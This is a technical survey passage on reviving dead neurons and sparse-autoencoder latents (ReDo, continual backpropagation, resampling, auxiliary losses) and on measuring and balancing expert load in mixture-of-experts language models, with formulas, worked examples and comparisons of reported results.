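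The delayed penalty also prevented neurons from dying, but at 15 times the standard coefficient it left almost four times as many active, and the number kept rising during training. Nearly all the speed gain disappeared, and raising the coefficient further made training unstable. The slightly lower cross-entropy is not a clear advantage over reinitialisation, since the model had many more active neurons. On these results, reinitialisation is the better choice for a model that has to stay very sparse.

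### Recycling dormant neurons

Sokar and colleagues designed a more drastic reset, called ReDo, for agents that learn from rewards. In their Atari experiments it worked as follows:

1. Every 1,000 training steps, run a batch of 64 recorded game states through the network and compute each neuron's dormancy score.
2. Select every neuron whose score is at or below $\tau$. The researchers used 0.1 in most experiments and 0.025 at the standard replay ratio.
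3. Draw new incoming weights for these neurons from the distribution that initialised the network.
4. Set their outgoing weights to zero and continue training.

Giving a neuron new incoming weights usually makes it start to fire, and its old outgoing weights would then pass an arbitrary signal to the next layer. Setting the outgoing weights to zero prevents this. The reset then leaves the network's output unchanged if the neuron was completely dead, and removes only its small contribution if it was dormant.

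The neuron can still learn because its activation is no longer zero. The gradient on its outgoing weights depends on that activation, so these weights start to change at the next update. The incoming weights get no gradient until the outgoing ones have moved away from zero. If both were set to zero, neither would get a gradient and the neuron could not learn.

Setting the outgoing weights of revived neurons to random values gave lower scores on five Atari games than setting them to zero. The choice of incoming weights mattered less. Rescaling them to the average length among live neurons worked about as well as drawing them from the initial distribution.

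On 17 Atari games, with five runs each, ordinary agents' scores collapsed as the replay ratio rose, while agents that recycled dormant neurons benefited from the extra updates. The paper plots these scores but doesn't tabulate them. At a replay ratio of 1, recycling did better than weight decay, periodic resets of the last layer or a learning rate four times lower. It also did better than making the layers two or four times as wide. Widening them barely changed the share of dormant neurons.

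Recycling also helped agents learn more from limited experience. Given the same number of updates, an agent with recycling and a replay ratio of 1 scored nearly as well after 2.5 million frames as an agent with a ratio of 0.25 did after 10 million.

On the simulated robots, the evidence of a gain was no clearer with even narrower networks, at a quarter of the normal width. The average return rose from 2,016 to 2,115, with spreads of 102 and 212 respectively.

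Recycling slightly increased diversity. In the game DemonAttack, the effective rank of a 512-neuron layer rose from 449 to 471, so the revived neurons were not all copies of existing ones. However, effective rank does not measure how useful they were.

In a very sparse language model, these settings would reset most of a layer's working neurons, even with $\tau = 0$. A neuron that fires on 0.5% of tokens, the mean rate in Cetin and colleagues' model, has a 73% chance of staying silent on 64 independent tokens. The sample has to be large enough that working neurons with low firing rates are likely to fire at least once. Even then, a threshold based on mean activation could still reset useful neurons that respond to rare inputs.

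### Replacing a few neurons at a time

Continual backpropagation, the method that Dohare and colleagues used to prevent loss of plasticity, replaces neurons gradually. It keeps a running estimate of each neuron's usefulness, called its utility:

$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\,u_i + (1-\eta)\,|h_i| \sum_k |v_{ik}| .$$

$\eta$ sets how slowly the average changes, $h_i$ is the neuron's activation and $v_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights. A neuron scores low if it is rarely active, fires weakly or has small outgoing weights. The dormancy score would not detect the last case.

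*CBPNet* (2025), which applies the method to small devices, describes the replacement step. Each neuron has an age counter, and only neurons above a minimum age are candidates for replacement. The method replaces the candidates with the lowest utility at a small rate $\rho$, drawing new incoming weights and setting the outgoing ones to zero. With $\rho = 10^{-4}$ and 1,000 candidates, it would replace one neuron every ten steps on average. Without the minimum age, the method would keep replacing the same neurons, because a new neuron's outgoing weights are zero and so its utility is too.

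ReDo replaces all neurons that score below a threshold at once, and replaces none if they all score above it. Continual backpropagation replaces the lowest-ranked neurons, so it can keep replacing neurons even when all of them are useful. Sokar and colleagues found that the two ways of selecting neurons gave similar results on a common schedule, although the running average used in continual backpropagation needs extra storage and computation.

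Dohare and colleagues point out that utility depends only on current data, so continual backpropagation can replace a neuron that was essential for an earlier task. The method therefore does nothing to prevent forgetting. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) found that continual backpropagation generally failed to beat the unmodified agent on simulated robots, and suggests that the main difficulty there was keeping old knowledge. Replacing neurons helps only if the network has too few neurons that can learn.

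The utility formula also needs to suit the activation function. A tanh neuron has almost no gradient when its output is near −1 or 1, the limits of its range, yet the formula gives it a high score there. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) therefore replaces $|h_i|$ with $1-h_i^2$, the slope of tanh, which falls to zero at those limits.

Other variants reset less than a whole neuron. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) partially resets every neuron, by an amount that depends on its utility. *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a method that resets individual weights, choosing those that are smallest or whose product with their gradient is smallest. The second rule needs care in a ReLU network, because a dead neuron's incoming and outgoing weights all have zero gradient and would tie for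 last place.

### Resampling autoencoder latents

In a sparse autoencoder, the reconstruction error shows which inputs the live latents handle badly, so a reset can aim dead latents at those inputs. Bricken and colleagues did this four times, at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a million-step run:

1. Find the latents that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
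3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs with probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Scale the input to length 1 and use it as the latent's decoder vector.
5. Use the same direction for the encoder vector, with a fifth of the average length among live latents, and set the latent's encoder bias to zero.
6. Clear Adam's running averages for all the weights and biases that changed.

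An input with twice the loss of another is four times as likely to be drawn. The short encoder vector makes the latent fire weakly at first, and only on inputs similar to the one it came from. Like the zero outgoing weights in ReDo, the short vector limits the disturbance, but it lets the latent contribute immediately.

Bricken and colleagues report that resampling lowered the total loss and produced more latents with a recognisable meaning. Resampling did better than leaving dead latents alone or giving them random weights. But each round caused a jump in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge. The practitioner's post *my best guess at the important tricks for training 1l saes* recommends softening the jump by cutting the learning rate to a tenth after each round and raising it back over 1,000 steps.

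Later versions use the residual, the part of the input that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, instead of the whole input. Live latents may already represent most of the input, so a latent that copies all of it would partly duplicate them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) gives each dead latent the residual of a random input, scaled to length 1 for the decoder and 0.1 for the encoder.

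*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) resamples each dead latent from the input with the largest residual in the batch. In an ordinary autoencoder, this rule would give every dead latent the same direction. It can work in this design because each latent connects to only some of the input dimensions and copies the residual only in those dimensions. The method switches resampling off when more than 80% of latents are dead.

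### Matched initialisation and the auxiliary loss

Gao and colleagues combined two measures that need no sudden resets. One is to initialise each latent with its encoder and decoder vectors pointing in the same direction, though they can diverge during training.

A short calculation suggests why this helps. Suppose that a latent with decoder vector $v$ raises its activation $a$ slightly above zero while the reconstruction error is $e$. The squared error changes at the rate

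$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\lVert e - a v\rVert^2\Big|_{a=0} = -2\,e\cdot v .$$

Early in training, the autoencoder reconstructs little, so $e$ is close to the centred input $x$. If $v$ points in the same direction as the encoder vector, $x \cdot v$ is positive whenever the latent fires, and a larger activation reduces the error. If $v$ is an unrelated random direction, $x \cdot v$ is negative about half the time, and training then pushes the activation down.

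The second measure is an auxiliary loss, often called AuxK, which trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. The main reconstruction $\hat{x}$ leaves an error $e = x - \hat{x}$. Among the latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens, the method takes the 512 with the largest pre-activations and uses them to produce an estimate $\hat{e}$ of this error. The full training loss is

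$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert e-\hat{e}\rVert^2 .$$

The second term gives the selected latents a gradient even though they add nothing to the main reconstruction. Once a selected latent predicts part of the error well enough to rank among the top $k$, it joins the live latents. The extra term adds about 10% to the computation, and Gao and colleagues found that the exact settings made little difference.

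Their figures of up to 90% dead latents without these measures and 7% with them come from different autoencoders. The first had 2 million latents and was trained on GPT-2's activations. The second had 16 million and was trained on GPT-4's, and the researchers lacked the resources to train it to convergence. In the tests on GPT-2, the two measures together accounted for most of the reduction. In the same study, ReLU autoencoders with four rounds of resampling generally had no more dead latents than those with the auxiliary loss, so the loss's main advantage may be smoother training.

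*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) isolates the effect of the auxiliary loss better than the earlier work. At a width of 65,536, it reports almost no dead latents with the loss on, but 61% to 83% dead with it off, depending on the layer. Scoring latents by their angle to the input, instead of by the dot product, lowered the dead share without the loss to between 28% and 72%. With the loss on, both designs had at least 99% of their latents alive and nearly the same reconstruction quality, yet the angle-based one was 14.6% better at isolating known concepts. Designs with similar live counts can therefore differ in what their latents represent.

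*Explanations that Transfer* gives a clear example of reviving dead latents without improving performance. In its medical search system, which had 9,216 latents, the auxiliary loss cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 with 64 active, and from 1,296 to 184 with 128 active. Search quality on the training collection did not change. On five other collections, it was about the same in seven of ten comparisons and lower in three, with the largest drop from 39.6 to 33.1 on a 100-point scale. These figures are uncertain because each setting had only three seeds, but they show no sign that the revived latents helped.

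### Latents that the auxiliary loss misses

The auxiliary loss works slowly when few latents are active. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), the sparsest autoencoders took much longer to clear their dead latents, particularly when they were wide, and some never cleared them all. This is likely because a revived latent must outrank more of the other latents to enter a smaller top $k$.

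Some implementations apply a ReLU before the auxiliary reconstruction, so latents whose pre-activations are always negative output zero and get no gradient. This may be one reason why 72% of latents died in Simon and colleagues' experiments on AlphaFold3, which used the same auxiliary losses as for GPT-2. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces the ReLU with a leaky version in the auxiliary path only. In a synthetic check, this gave a gradient to latents that had received none. The main path keeps its exact zeros, so the autoencoder stays sparse.

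The loss also skips latents that fire just often enough not to count as dead. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies a similar loss to these under-used latents.

A more direct approach is to reserve some activity for every latent. One of the methods in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) keeps each latent's strongest positive activation in a batch, then fills the remaining places by rank. This kind of treatment, combined with other changes such as a falling learning rate, substantially improved the recovery of known features, including rare ones. The comparison was between whole training recipes, so we can't tell from it how much the reserved places contributed. Reserving places also makes the dead count uninformative during training, because any latent with a positive pre-activation in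 a batch fires at least once in that batch.

### Preventing deaths with smoother or denser training

Switching to an activation function without a flat region helps only a little. When Sokar and colleagues replaced ReLU with Leaky ReLU, using a slope of 0.01 below zero, the share of dormant neurons fell only slightly. Recycling dormant neurons prevented the drop in performance with either function.

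In a language model, using a smooth activation function also loses the benefits of sparsity. Cetin and colleagues' SiLU model reached 47.1% accuracy and a cross-entropy of 2.240, better than any ReLU version in the table above. But it has no exact zeros to skip, and it ran 0.5% slower than the unpenalised ReLU model. SiLU is a good choice if speed and exact zeros don't matter.

Another option is to start with many active units and reduce the number during training. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe this method for autoencoders in which each latent has its own learned threshold. They set the initial biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input, then raise the sparsity penalty steadily from zero over the whole run. In an autoencoder with a million latents, each would initially fire on about 1% of inputs.

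The researchers add a small penalty on latents that do not fire, which pushes these latents towards their thresholds, and found it extremely helpful against dead latents. The printed formula uses the activation after thresholding, which would give no gradient to the encoder weights of a latent far below its threshold. The penalty's name, "pre-act loss", suggests that the code uses the pre-activation instead. The researchers present the recipe as informal advice and did not test each part separately.

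For top-k autoencoders, the equivalent is to start with a large $k$ and lower it gradually. Some practitioners report that a linear reduction fixed their dead latents, though they give no figures. With 8,192 latents, the average latent receives a gradient on 6.3% of inputs at a starting $k$ of 512, compared with 0.4% at a final $k$ of 32. More latents can therefore learn something useful before competition becomes severe. But Roy and colleagues also lowered $k$ during training and still ended with 34% to 63% of latents dead. Another practitioner almost eliminated dead latents by penalising differences between the latents' average pre-activations, which makes it harder for the same few to be selected on every input.

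*Aligned Training* (2026) constrains the weights during training, which avoids both resets and extra losses. It reports almost no dead latents at a width of 4,096, compared with about 20% in standard ReLU autoencoders, and a similar reduction in top-k autoencoders with about 65,000 latents. Preventing deaths this way would remove the need to choose a window or a reset schedule, but the latents still need to pass the same checks as revived ones.

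### Checks after treatment

A lower count of dead neurons shows only that more neurons fire. *Local Redundancy* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the share of dead neurons poorly predicts performance on new tasks. The checks below compare a treated network with an untreated copy from the same checkpoint, after the same amount of training on the same data.

| Check | Method | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
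| Deaths | Count dead units on a large held-out sample with the weights fixed | The count is low only on training batches |
| Activity | Compare the number of units active per input | The treated network is less sparse |
| Loss | Compare held-out loss over several seeds | The loss is unchanged or higher |
| Survival | Switch the remedy off, continue training and track the revived units | Most of them die again |
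| Contribution | Set the revived units' outputs to zero and measure the loss again | The loss does not rise |

If the treated network is less sparse than the untreated one, their losses are not directly comparable until the penalty or $k$ is adjusted so that their activity matches. If the remedy is meant to preserve the network's ability to learn from changing data, the loss on a held-out task after a fixed amount of training matters more than the current loss.

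Checking that revived neurons survive is especially important when a remedy acts at every step. Cetin and colleagues added noise to dead gates throughout training, so some of the neurons they counted as alive might soon die without it. Tracking the revived neurons for a few thousand steps with the noise off would show whether they do. For autoencoders, the same test requires turning off the auxiliary loss.

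The contribution check can compare the effect of removing the revived units with that of removing an equal number of units that never died and have similar firing rates. If removing the revived units raises the loss much less, they are working but adding little. Even a clear rise doesn't prove that the network needs them, because they may have taken over work from existing units. Briefly training the network after removing them tests for this. If the loss soon returns to its earlier level, the remaining units can do the same work, and deleting the revived ones saves memory without a lasting rise in loss.

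## Measuring and balancing the use of experts

An expert that receives no tokens may still contain neurons that would fire if tokens reached them. Most remedies for unused experts therefore change the router rather than the experts' weights.

### How a router comes to favour a few experts

The router multiplies a token's hidden state $x$ by a learned matrix $W_r$ to get one score per expert. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, turned the scores into an output as follows:

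$$g(x) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{KeepTop}_k(xW_r)\big), \qquad y = \sum_i g_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. KeepTop$_k$ replaces all but the $k$ largest scores with $-\infty$. The softmax function then turns the remaining scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and gives every other expert a weight of zero. Many later routers apply a softmax or a sigmoid to all the scores first and then keep the $k$ largest.

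An expert with zero weight for a token gets no gradient from it, so only the chosen experts learn from that token. If two experts start out equally good but one happens to receive slightly more tokens to train on, that one improves faster. Giving it more weight then reduces the loss, so training raises its score, and the router sends it still more tokens. With a softmax over all the experts, raising one expert's weight also lowers the others'.

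*OLMoE* (2024), which documents an open language model, includes a test run without balancing. At first, the router in the first layer sent every token to the same expert. It later began to use a second, while the others stayed almost idle. After a few billion tokens, the loss was already higher than in a run with balancing. According to *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), neglected experts get too little gradient to learn, and overloaded ones slow down the whole system.

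### Measures of load

Let $f_i$ be the load of expert $i$, the fraction of all token assignments that go to it. With $N$ experts, an even share is $1/N$, and an expert with a load of zero is dead on the sample. Two common measures of imbalance are

$$\text{CV} = \sqrt{N\sum_i f_i^2 - 1}, \qquad \text{MaxVio} = N\max_i f_i - 1 .$$

One measure of load imbalance across experts is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the loads divided by their mean. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a second measure, the busiest expert's load minus the mean load, divided by the mean load.

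If eight experts have loads of 40, 25, 15, 10, 5, 3, 2 and 0%, the mean load is 12.5%. The squared loads add up to 0.2588, so the coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{8 \times 0.2588 - 1}$, or about 1.03. The largest load is 3.2 times the mean, so the largest excess is 2.2. The entropy of the loads is 1.56, and its exponential, the effective number, is about 4.8.

The table compares this layer with one in which a single expert has 40% of the load and the other seven have 8.6% each.

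| | Example | One busy expert, seven equal | Even use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead experts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Effective number | 4.8 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Coefficient of variation | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Largest excess over the mean | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 |

The largest excess is the same in the first two layers, although only one of them has a dead expert. It is the right measure for speed because, if each expert runs on its own processor, the others must wait for the busiest one, which takes 3.2 times as long as it would with even loads. The effective number of experts and the count of dead experts are better measures of wasted capacity.

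Shazeer and colleagues trained a model with 256 experts, 4 of them active per word, with and without penalties on imbalance. Without any penalty, the coefficient of variation of the experts' loads was 3.01, and the busiest expert had 17.8 times the mean load, so it processed about 28% of all words. If $m$ of $N$ experts share the work equally and the rest are idle, the coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{N/m-1}$, so 25 equally used experts out of 256 would give about the same value.

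Quality fell by about as much as this figure suggests. The unbalanced 256-expert model had a perplexity of 39.8, almost the same as the 39.7 of a balanced model with only 32 experts. With balancing, the 256-expert model reached about 35.6.

An expert's load can also differ from its importance, which Shazeer and colleagues define as the sum of its weights $g_i$. An expert that processes a few tokens with large weights can have the same importance as one that processes many with small weights. Neither measure shows whether the experts compute different things.

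### How the measuring window changes the result

During training, each processor works on a micro-batch, which often contains only a few sequences. A global batch contains all the tokens that contribute to one weight update. A layer can be balanced over one type of batch and badly unbalanced over the other.

Suppose a layer has four experts and each token goes to one of them. The router splits a micro-batch of code evenly between experts A and B, and an equally large micro-batch of prose evenly between C and D. Within each micro-batch, two experts are idle and the other two receive twice the mean load, so the largest excess is 1. Over both micro-batches together, all four experts have the same load and the excess is 0.

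Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*, measured expert load in a model with 7.5 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer. In one version, the busiest expert had 1.74 times its even share over a global batch (an excess of 0.74) but 6.38 times over a micro-batch (an excess of 5.38).

Part of the imbalance in a small batch is chance. If a router sends each token to 8 of 384 experts at random, the average expert receives about 85 tokens out of 4,096, and the busiest typically receives around 30% more. Over a batch of 46 million tokens, that excess would be only about 0.3%. Measures based on squared loads are also higher on average in small batches than over the whole dataset, because random variation adds to the squares. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*, consider mini-batch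 statistics both noisy and biased. They instead balance a running estimate of the expected load, and report better results than with the usual loss or bias methods.

The reported imbalance also depends on how a paper summarises the layers. Wang and colleagues averaged the largest excess over all layers of their models and reported values of 0.04. Neitemeier and colleagues reported 0.74 for the worst layer, which does not show that their router was almost 20 times less balanced than Wang and colleagues'.

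### Load by layer and subject

The released OLMoE model has 64 experts per layer and sends each token to 8 of them, so each expert would process 12.5% of the tokens if use were even. *OLMoE* measured the actual shares on several kinds of text. On C4, a broad collection of web pages, the shares were fairly even. But on scientific papers from arXiv, one expert in the first layer processed nearly 100% of the tokens, which is about eight times its even share and close to the maximum possible. A layer that looks balanced on one dataset can therefore be highly unbalanced on another.

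Mixtral-8x7B, an earlier model with 8 experts per layer and 2 active, used its experts almost evenly in every measured layer and on every kind of text. *OLMoE* suggests that Mixtral's experts started as copies of one dense model's feed-forward block, which may have limited how far they could diverge.

The training method also affects how evenly text is divided among experts. In *ReMoE* (2024), most experts in a standard model with 8 experts per layer received similar shares of every kind of text. The division was far less even in a version whose router used a ReLU instead of the top-k rule. In one middle layer of that version, a single expert received more than half of the tokens from arXiv, GitHub and StackExchange.

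Routing can also depend more on the token than on the subject. *OpenMoE* (2024) found little specialisation by subject but a strong tendency to send a given token to the same few experts regardless of context. In the OLMoE model, one expert handled mostly non-Latin characters, and another handled words about family members, which are common in books and rare in scientific papers. An expert that seems to specialise in a subject may therefore be responding only to that subject's vocabulary. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing reflects the geometry of the hidden states and not necessarily expertise in a subject.

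*MoE World Tour* says that routers in the first few layers are often hard to balance, which is why some developers use ordinary feed-forward blocks there. *OLMoE* compared the router's choices at earlier checkpoints with its final ones. After 1% of training, up to about 60% of the choices already matched, but the first layer settled much more slowly. While that layer's routing is still changing, an expert can suddenly receive many more tokens than before.

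### Adding a balancing loss

Shazeer and colleagues added two penalties to the training loss, proportional to the squared coefficients of variation of importance and of load. A count of tokens has no useful gradient, so they replaced load with a smooth estimate, adding random noise to the router's scores and computing the probability that each expert would be among the top $k$.

Either penalty alone lowered perplexity from 39.8 to about 35.6. Raising the weight of both from 0.01 to 1 reduced the busiest expert's load from 1.37 to 1.07 times the mean, but perplexity stayed at 35.7. Most of the benefit therefore came from preventing collapse, and balancing the load further brought no measurable improvement.

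Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, used a simpler penalty that is still common:

$$L_{\text{bal}} = \alpha N \sum_i f_i P_i ,$$

where $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives expert $i$ over the batch. The load $f_i$ has no gradient, but $P_i$ does. If the two are equal, the sum multiplied by $N$ is $1+\text{CV}^2$, which gives 2.07 for the example above and 1 for even use. Fedus and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$ and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without disturbing the main loss.

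The penalty's gradient on a token's score for expert $j$ is proportional to

$$p_j\Big(f_j - \sum_i f_i\,p_i\Big),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the router gives expert $j$ for this token. An expert with a low load gets a push upwards, but the push is proportional to $p_j$. At a probability of 0.0001, it is about a thousand times weaker than at 0.1 if the loads are the same. The penalty is therefore good at preventing collapse and slow to reverse it.

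A low penalty doesn't guarantee even load either. Suppose 60% of tokens prefer the first of two experts by 51% to 49%, and the other 40% prefer the second by 90% to 10%. The loads are 60% and 40%, but $N\sum_i f_i P_i$ is 0.94, lower than the 1 that an even split gives. Fedus and colleagues state that even use minimises the penalty, which is not strictly true when $f_i$ and $P_i$ differ. Logging the loads themselves is safer.

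The penalty's strength $\alpha$ is hard to choose. Wang and colleagues found that routing collapsed when $\alpha$ was too small and that the model's predictions got worse when it was too large. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* explains that the penalty's gradients can conflict with those of the main task and distort the training of both the router and the experts.

### Capacity limits and dropped tokens

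Some systems reserve a fixed number of places for each expert, because their hardware needs to know the size of every computation in advance:

$$\text{capacity} = \frac{\text{tokens in the batch}}{\text{number of experts}} \times \text{capacity factor}.$$

This formula applies when each token goes to one expert. Tokens sent to an expert that is already full skip it and pass unchanged to the next layer.

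With 800 tokens and the eight loads from the example, the experts would receive 320, 200, 120, 80, 40, 24, 16 and 0 tokens. A capacity factor of 1.25 gives each expert 125 places. The first expert then drops 195 tokens and the second drops 75, so 34% of all tokens skip the layer. A factor of 2 reduces this to 15%. Avoiding all drops requires a factor of 3.2, which is 1 plus the largest excess, and leaves 69% of the places empty.

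A capacity limit can save time if the router is already well balanced. Fedus and colleagues typically saw fewer than 1% of tokens dropped. In their model with 128 experts, lowering the capacity factor from 2 to 1 increased training speed by 16% and raised log-perplexity only from 1.554 to 1.561.

Capacity limits can hide the router's imbalance without correcting it. In the example, no expert processes more than 125 tokens, so a count taken after dropping looks much more even than the router's assignments. Load counts should therefore include the dropped tokens. *OLMoE* and many other recent designs avoid dropping tokens by processing groups of different sizes, so overload slows processing instead of reducing accuracy.

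### Letting experts choose tokens

Another approach, called expert choice, reverses the selection, so that each expert picks the same fixed number of tokens from the batch and all loads are equal. In an *OLMoE* comparison with 8 experts per layer, expert choice processed 29,400 tokens per second on each processor, about 20% more than the 24,400 of ordinary routing. But ordinary routing gave better results on every task for the same number of training tokens. Expert choice had done better in its original experiments, possibly because the version of ordinary routing used there dropped tokens.

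This method balances the load across experts but can treat tokens unequally, since several experts may pick the same token and none may pick another. It is also hard to use when a model generates text one token at a time, because the later tokens don't exist yet for experts to choose from.

For language models, it creates a more serious problem during training. Whether an expert picks a token depends on how the token ranks against later ones, so the choice can reveal something about the text that the model is supposed to predict. Wang and colleagues calculated that each layer can leak more than

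$$k\,\log_2\frac{1-R}{R} \quad\text{bits per token, where } R = \frac{k}{N}.$$

With 2 of 16 experts active on average and nine such layers, this adds up to about 50 bits. Identifying one token in the vocabulary of about 32,000 takes only 15 bits.

They then looked for the leak in a model with 2 billion parameters. When the experts chose from groups of 512 tokens instead of 8,192, the training loss fell abnormally, by about 10%. Shuffling the tokens between groups removed the drop, which is strong evidence that the model was exploiting information about later tokens. A low training loss is therefore misleading with this method.

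### Adjusting a bias for each expert

Wang and colleagues balance the load without adding a loss. Each expert has a bias $b_i$, and the router selects the $k$ experts with the largest $s_i + b_i$, where $s_i$ is the ordinary score. The chosen experts' outputs are still weighted by $s_i$ alone. After each batch, the biases change by a fixed step:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u\,\text{sign}(\bar c - c_i),$$

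where $c_i$ is the number of tokens that expert $i$ received and $\bar c$ is the average. A dead expert's bias keeps rising at the same speed, however low its score, until the router starts to select it. The update uses the previous batch because counts from the current one would leak information about later tokens.

The step size $u$ needs tuning. With 0.0001, the load stayed uneven for much of early training, and with 0.01, the biases fluctuated later. The researchers chose 0.001. At that step size, a bias takes 100 batches to move by a tenth of the range of a sigmoid score. Their models had 64 experts per layer, with 6 active.

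| Model | Method | Perplexity | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Balancing loss | 9.56 | 0.72 |
| 1 billion parameters | Bias | 9.50 | 0.04 |
| 3 billion parameters | Balancing loss | 7.97 | 0.52 |
| 3 billion parameters | Bias | 7.92 | 0.04 |

The bias method clearly improved the balance, but the small gain in perplexity may have another cause. Wang and colleagues define the balancing loss over a single sequence, whereas the bias depends on the load of a whole batch, so the comparison changes both the balancing method and the set of tokens over which load is measured.

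A bias evens out load but not importance. It can send an expert many tokens for which the expert's score is low, so the expert's output gets little weight. Measuring importance as well as load would reveal experts that receive many tokens but contribute little.

Quantile balancing removes the step size. For each token $t$, let $\tau_t$ be the $(k+1)$th largest biased score, which an expert has to beat to be among the top $k$. Expert $i$ succeeds if its bias is larger than the margin $\tau_t - s_{t,i}$. The method therefore sets

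$$b_i = \text{quantile}_{k/N}\{\tau_t - s_{t,i}\}$$

over the tokens of a batch, and uses the result for the next one. Suppose an expert should process a quarter of the tokens and its margins on eight tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4. Any bias between 0.2 and 0.5 selects it for exactly two of them. The balance in practice is only approximate, because the other experts' biases change at the same time and the next batch contains different tokens.

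In a large training run, each processor holds only part of the batch, and averaging the processors' separate quantiles does not give the overall quantile. Neitemeier and colleagues compute the exact overall quantile with little extra communication. Compared with averaging, this cut the largest excess over a global batch from 0.92 to 0.74 and reduced prediction error on all six benchmarks.

One bias per expert cannot balance every micro-batch separately. To do this, Neitemeier and colleagues adjust the gradient of each expert's score by adding a term proportional to the expert's excess load in the micro-batch. After 100 billion training tokens, the largest excess in a micro-batch was 3.49 with the term and 5.38 without it, but the average prediction error was 2.9% higher. In a run of 500 billion tokens with a limit on the added term, average accuracy was 48.56%, compared with 48.25% without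 the term. Each setting was run only once, so the effect on quality remains unclear.

### Micro-batch and global-batch balancing

In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the balancing loss depends on the window of tokens used to compute it. Common training software computes $f_i$ and $P_i$ for each micro-batch separately and then averages the losses. A micro-batch often contains text from a single source, so the loss pushes the router to spread even a batch of pure code over all the experts. Qiu and colleagues instead added up the token counts from all processors before computing the loss, which requires each processor to send only one number per expert.

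The table gives the number of sequences over which each model balanced its load, and the results on MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8k (school mathematics) and held-out text.

| Model and training tokens | Sequences | MMLU | GSM8k | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens | 4 | 41.6% | 13.6% | 8.167 |
| | 512 | 43.5% | 15.3% | 8.038 |
| 3.4 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 4 | 49.0% | 21.3% | 7.347 |
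| | 512 | 49.8% | 25.4% | 7.198 |
| 15 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 16 | 60.0% | 48.1% | 5.778 |
| | 512 | 60.8% | 54.3% | 5.603 |
| 43 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens | 8 | 55.0% | 42.1% | 5.862 |
| | 128 | 57.3% | 46.3% | 5.779 |

The wider window was better on every measure in all four settings. But single benchmark scores are noisy. For example, the second model scored higher on GSM8k with 128 sequences (28.8%) than with 512. Perplexity is less noisy, and most of its improvement had come by 128 sequences.

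Balancing the load over a larger batch helped because of the mixture of texts, not because more tokens gave less noisy counts. The researchers tested this by balancing over a random sample of tokens from the global batch, with only as many tokens as a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, nearly the same as the 8.038 for the full global batch and well below the 8.167 for ordinary micro-batches.

Weakening the micro-batch loss reduced perplexity less, to 8.154 at half strength and 8.159 at one-eighth strength.

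The window also mattered more than the choice between a loss and a bias. With the bias method, perplexity was 8.521 with counts from micro-batches and 8.080 with counts from the global batch. The loss and the bias differed by only 0.04 in perplexity when both used the global batch, so the advantage that Wang and colleagues found for the bias may have come largely from its window.

Switching from micro-batch to global balancing partway through training recovers only part of the benefit. The smallest model, trained for 100,000 steps, reached a perplexity of 7.383 with micro-batch balancing and 7.199 with global balancing. Switching after 10,000 steps gave 7.283, and switching after 50,000 gave 7.322. This fits the finding in *FLAME-MoE* (2025) that routers settle early. By the middle of training, routing in most layers matched its final state on over 70% of choices, and much of that agreement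 appeared within the first few thousand steps.

Global balancing is slower because the load across experts is less even within each micro-batch. In the 43-billion-parameter model, a training step took 1.64 seconds instead of 1.55. Adding a micro-batch loss at 1% of the global loss's strength reduced the step time to 1.59 seconds and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795. This is a good compromise for most training runs.

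Balancing over a narrow window can also make training unstable. *EMO* (2026) describes a model that routes all the tokens in a document to a limited set of experts. Balancing within micro-batches conflicted with this restriction and caused gradient spikes, while training was stable with global balancing.

### Why even load can suppress specialisation

Qiu and colleagues saw little difference in how often each expert processed code, mathematics and literature with micro-batch balancing, but clear differences with global balancing. Under global balancing, several kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, hardly any of which were among the most used for code.

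Balancing load globally still restricts how experts can divide the work. Suppose half of all tokens need the same skill, and a layer has eight experts with one active per token. Equal load limits each expert to 12.5% of tokens, so at least four experts have to learn that skill, whether or not it needs so much capacity. An expert for a skill that only 2% of tokens need must also process unrelated tokens to reach its quota.

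*Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) tested a balancing penalty on artificial data with known proportions for each true expert. A stronger penalty pushed the effective number of experts towards the total, as intended, but it could make training succeed less often within the allotted steps, even when the true proportions were equal. It also left no lightly used experts to remove afterwards. These experts are linear functions, much simpler than those in a language model, so the result shows that a balancing penalty can do harm but not how much it would do in practice.

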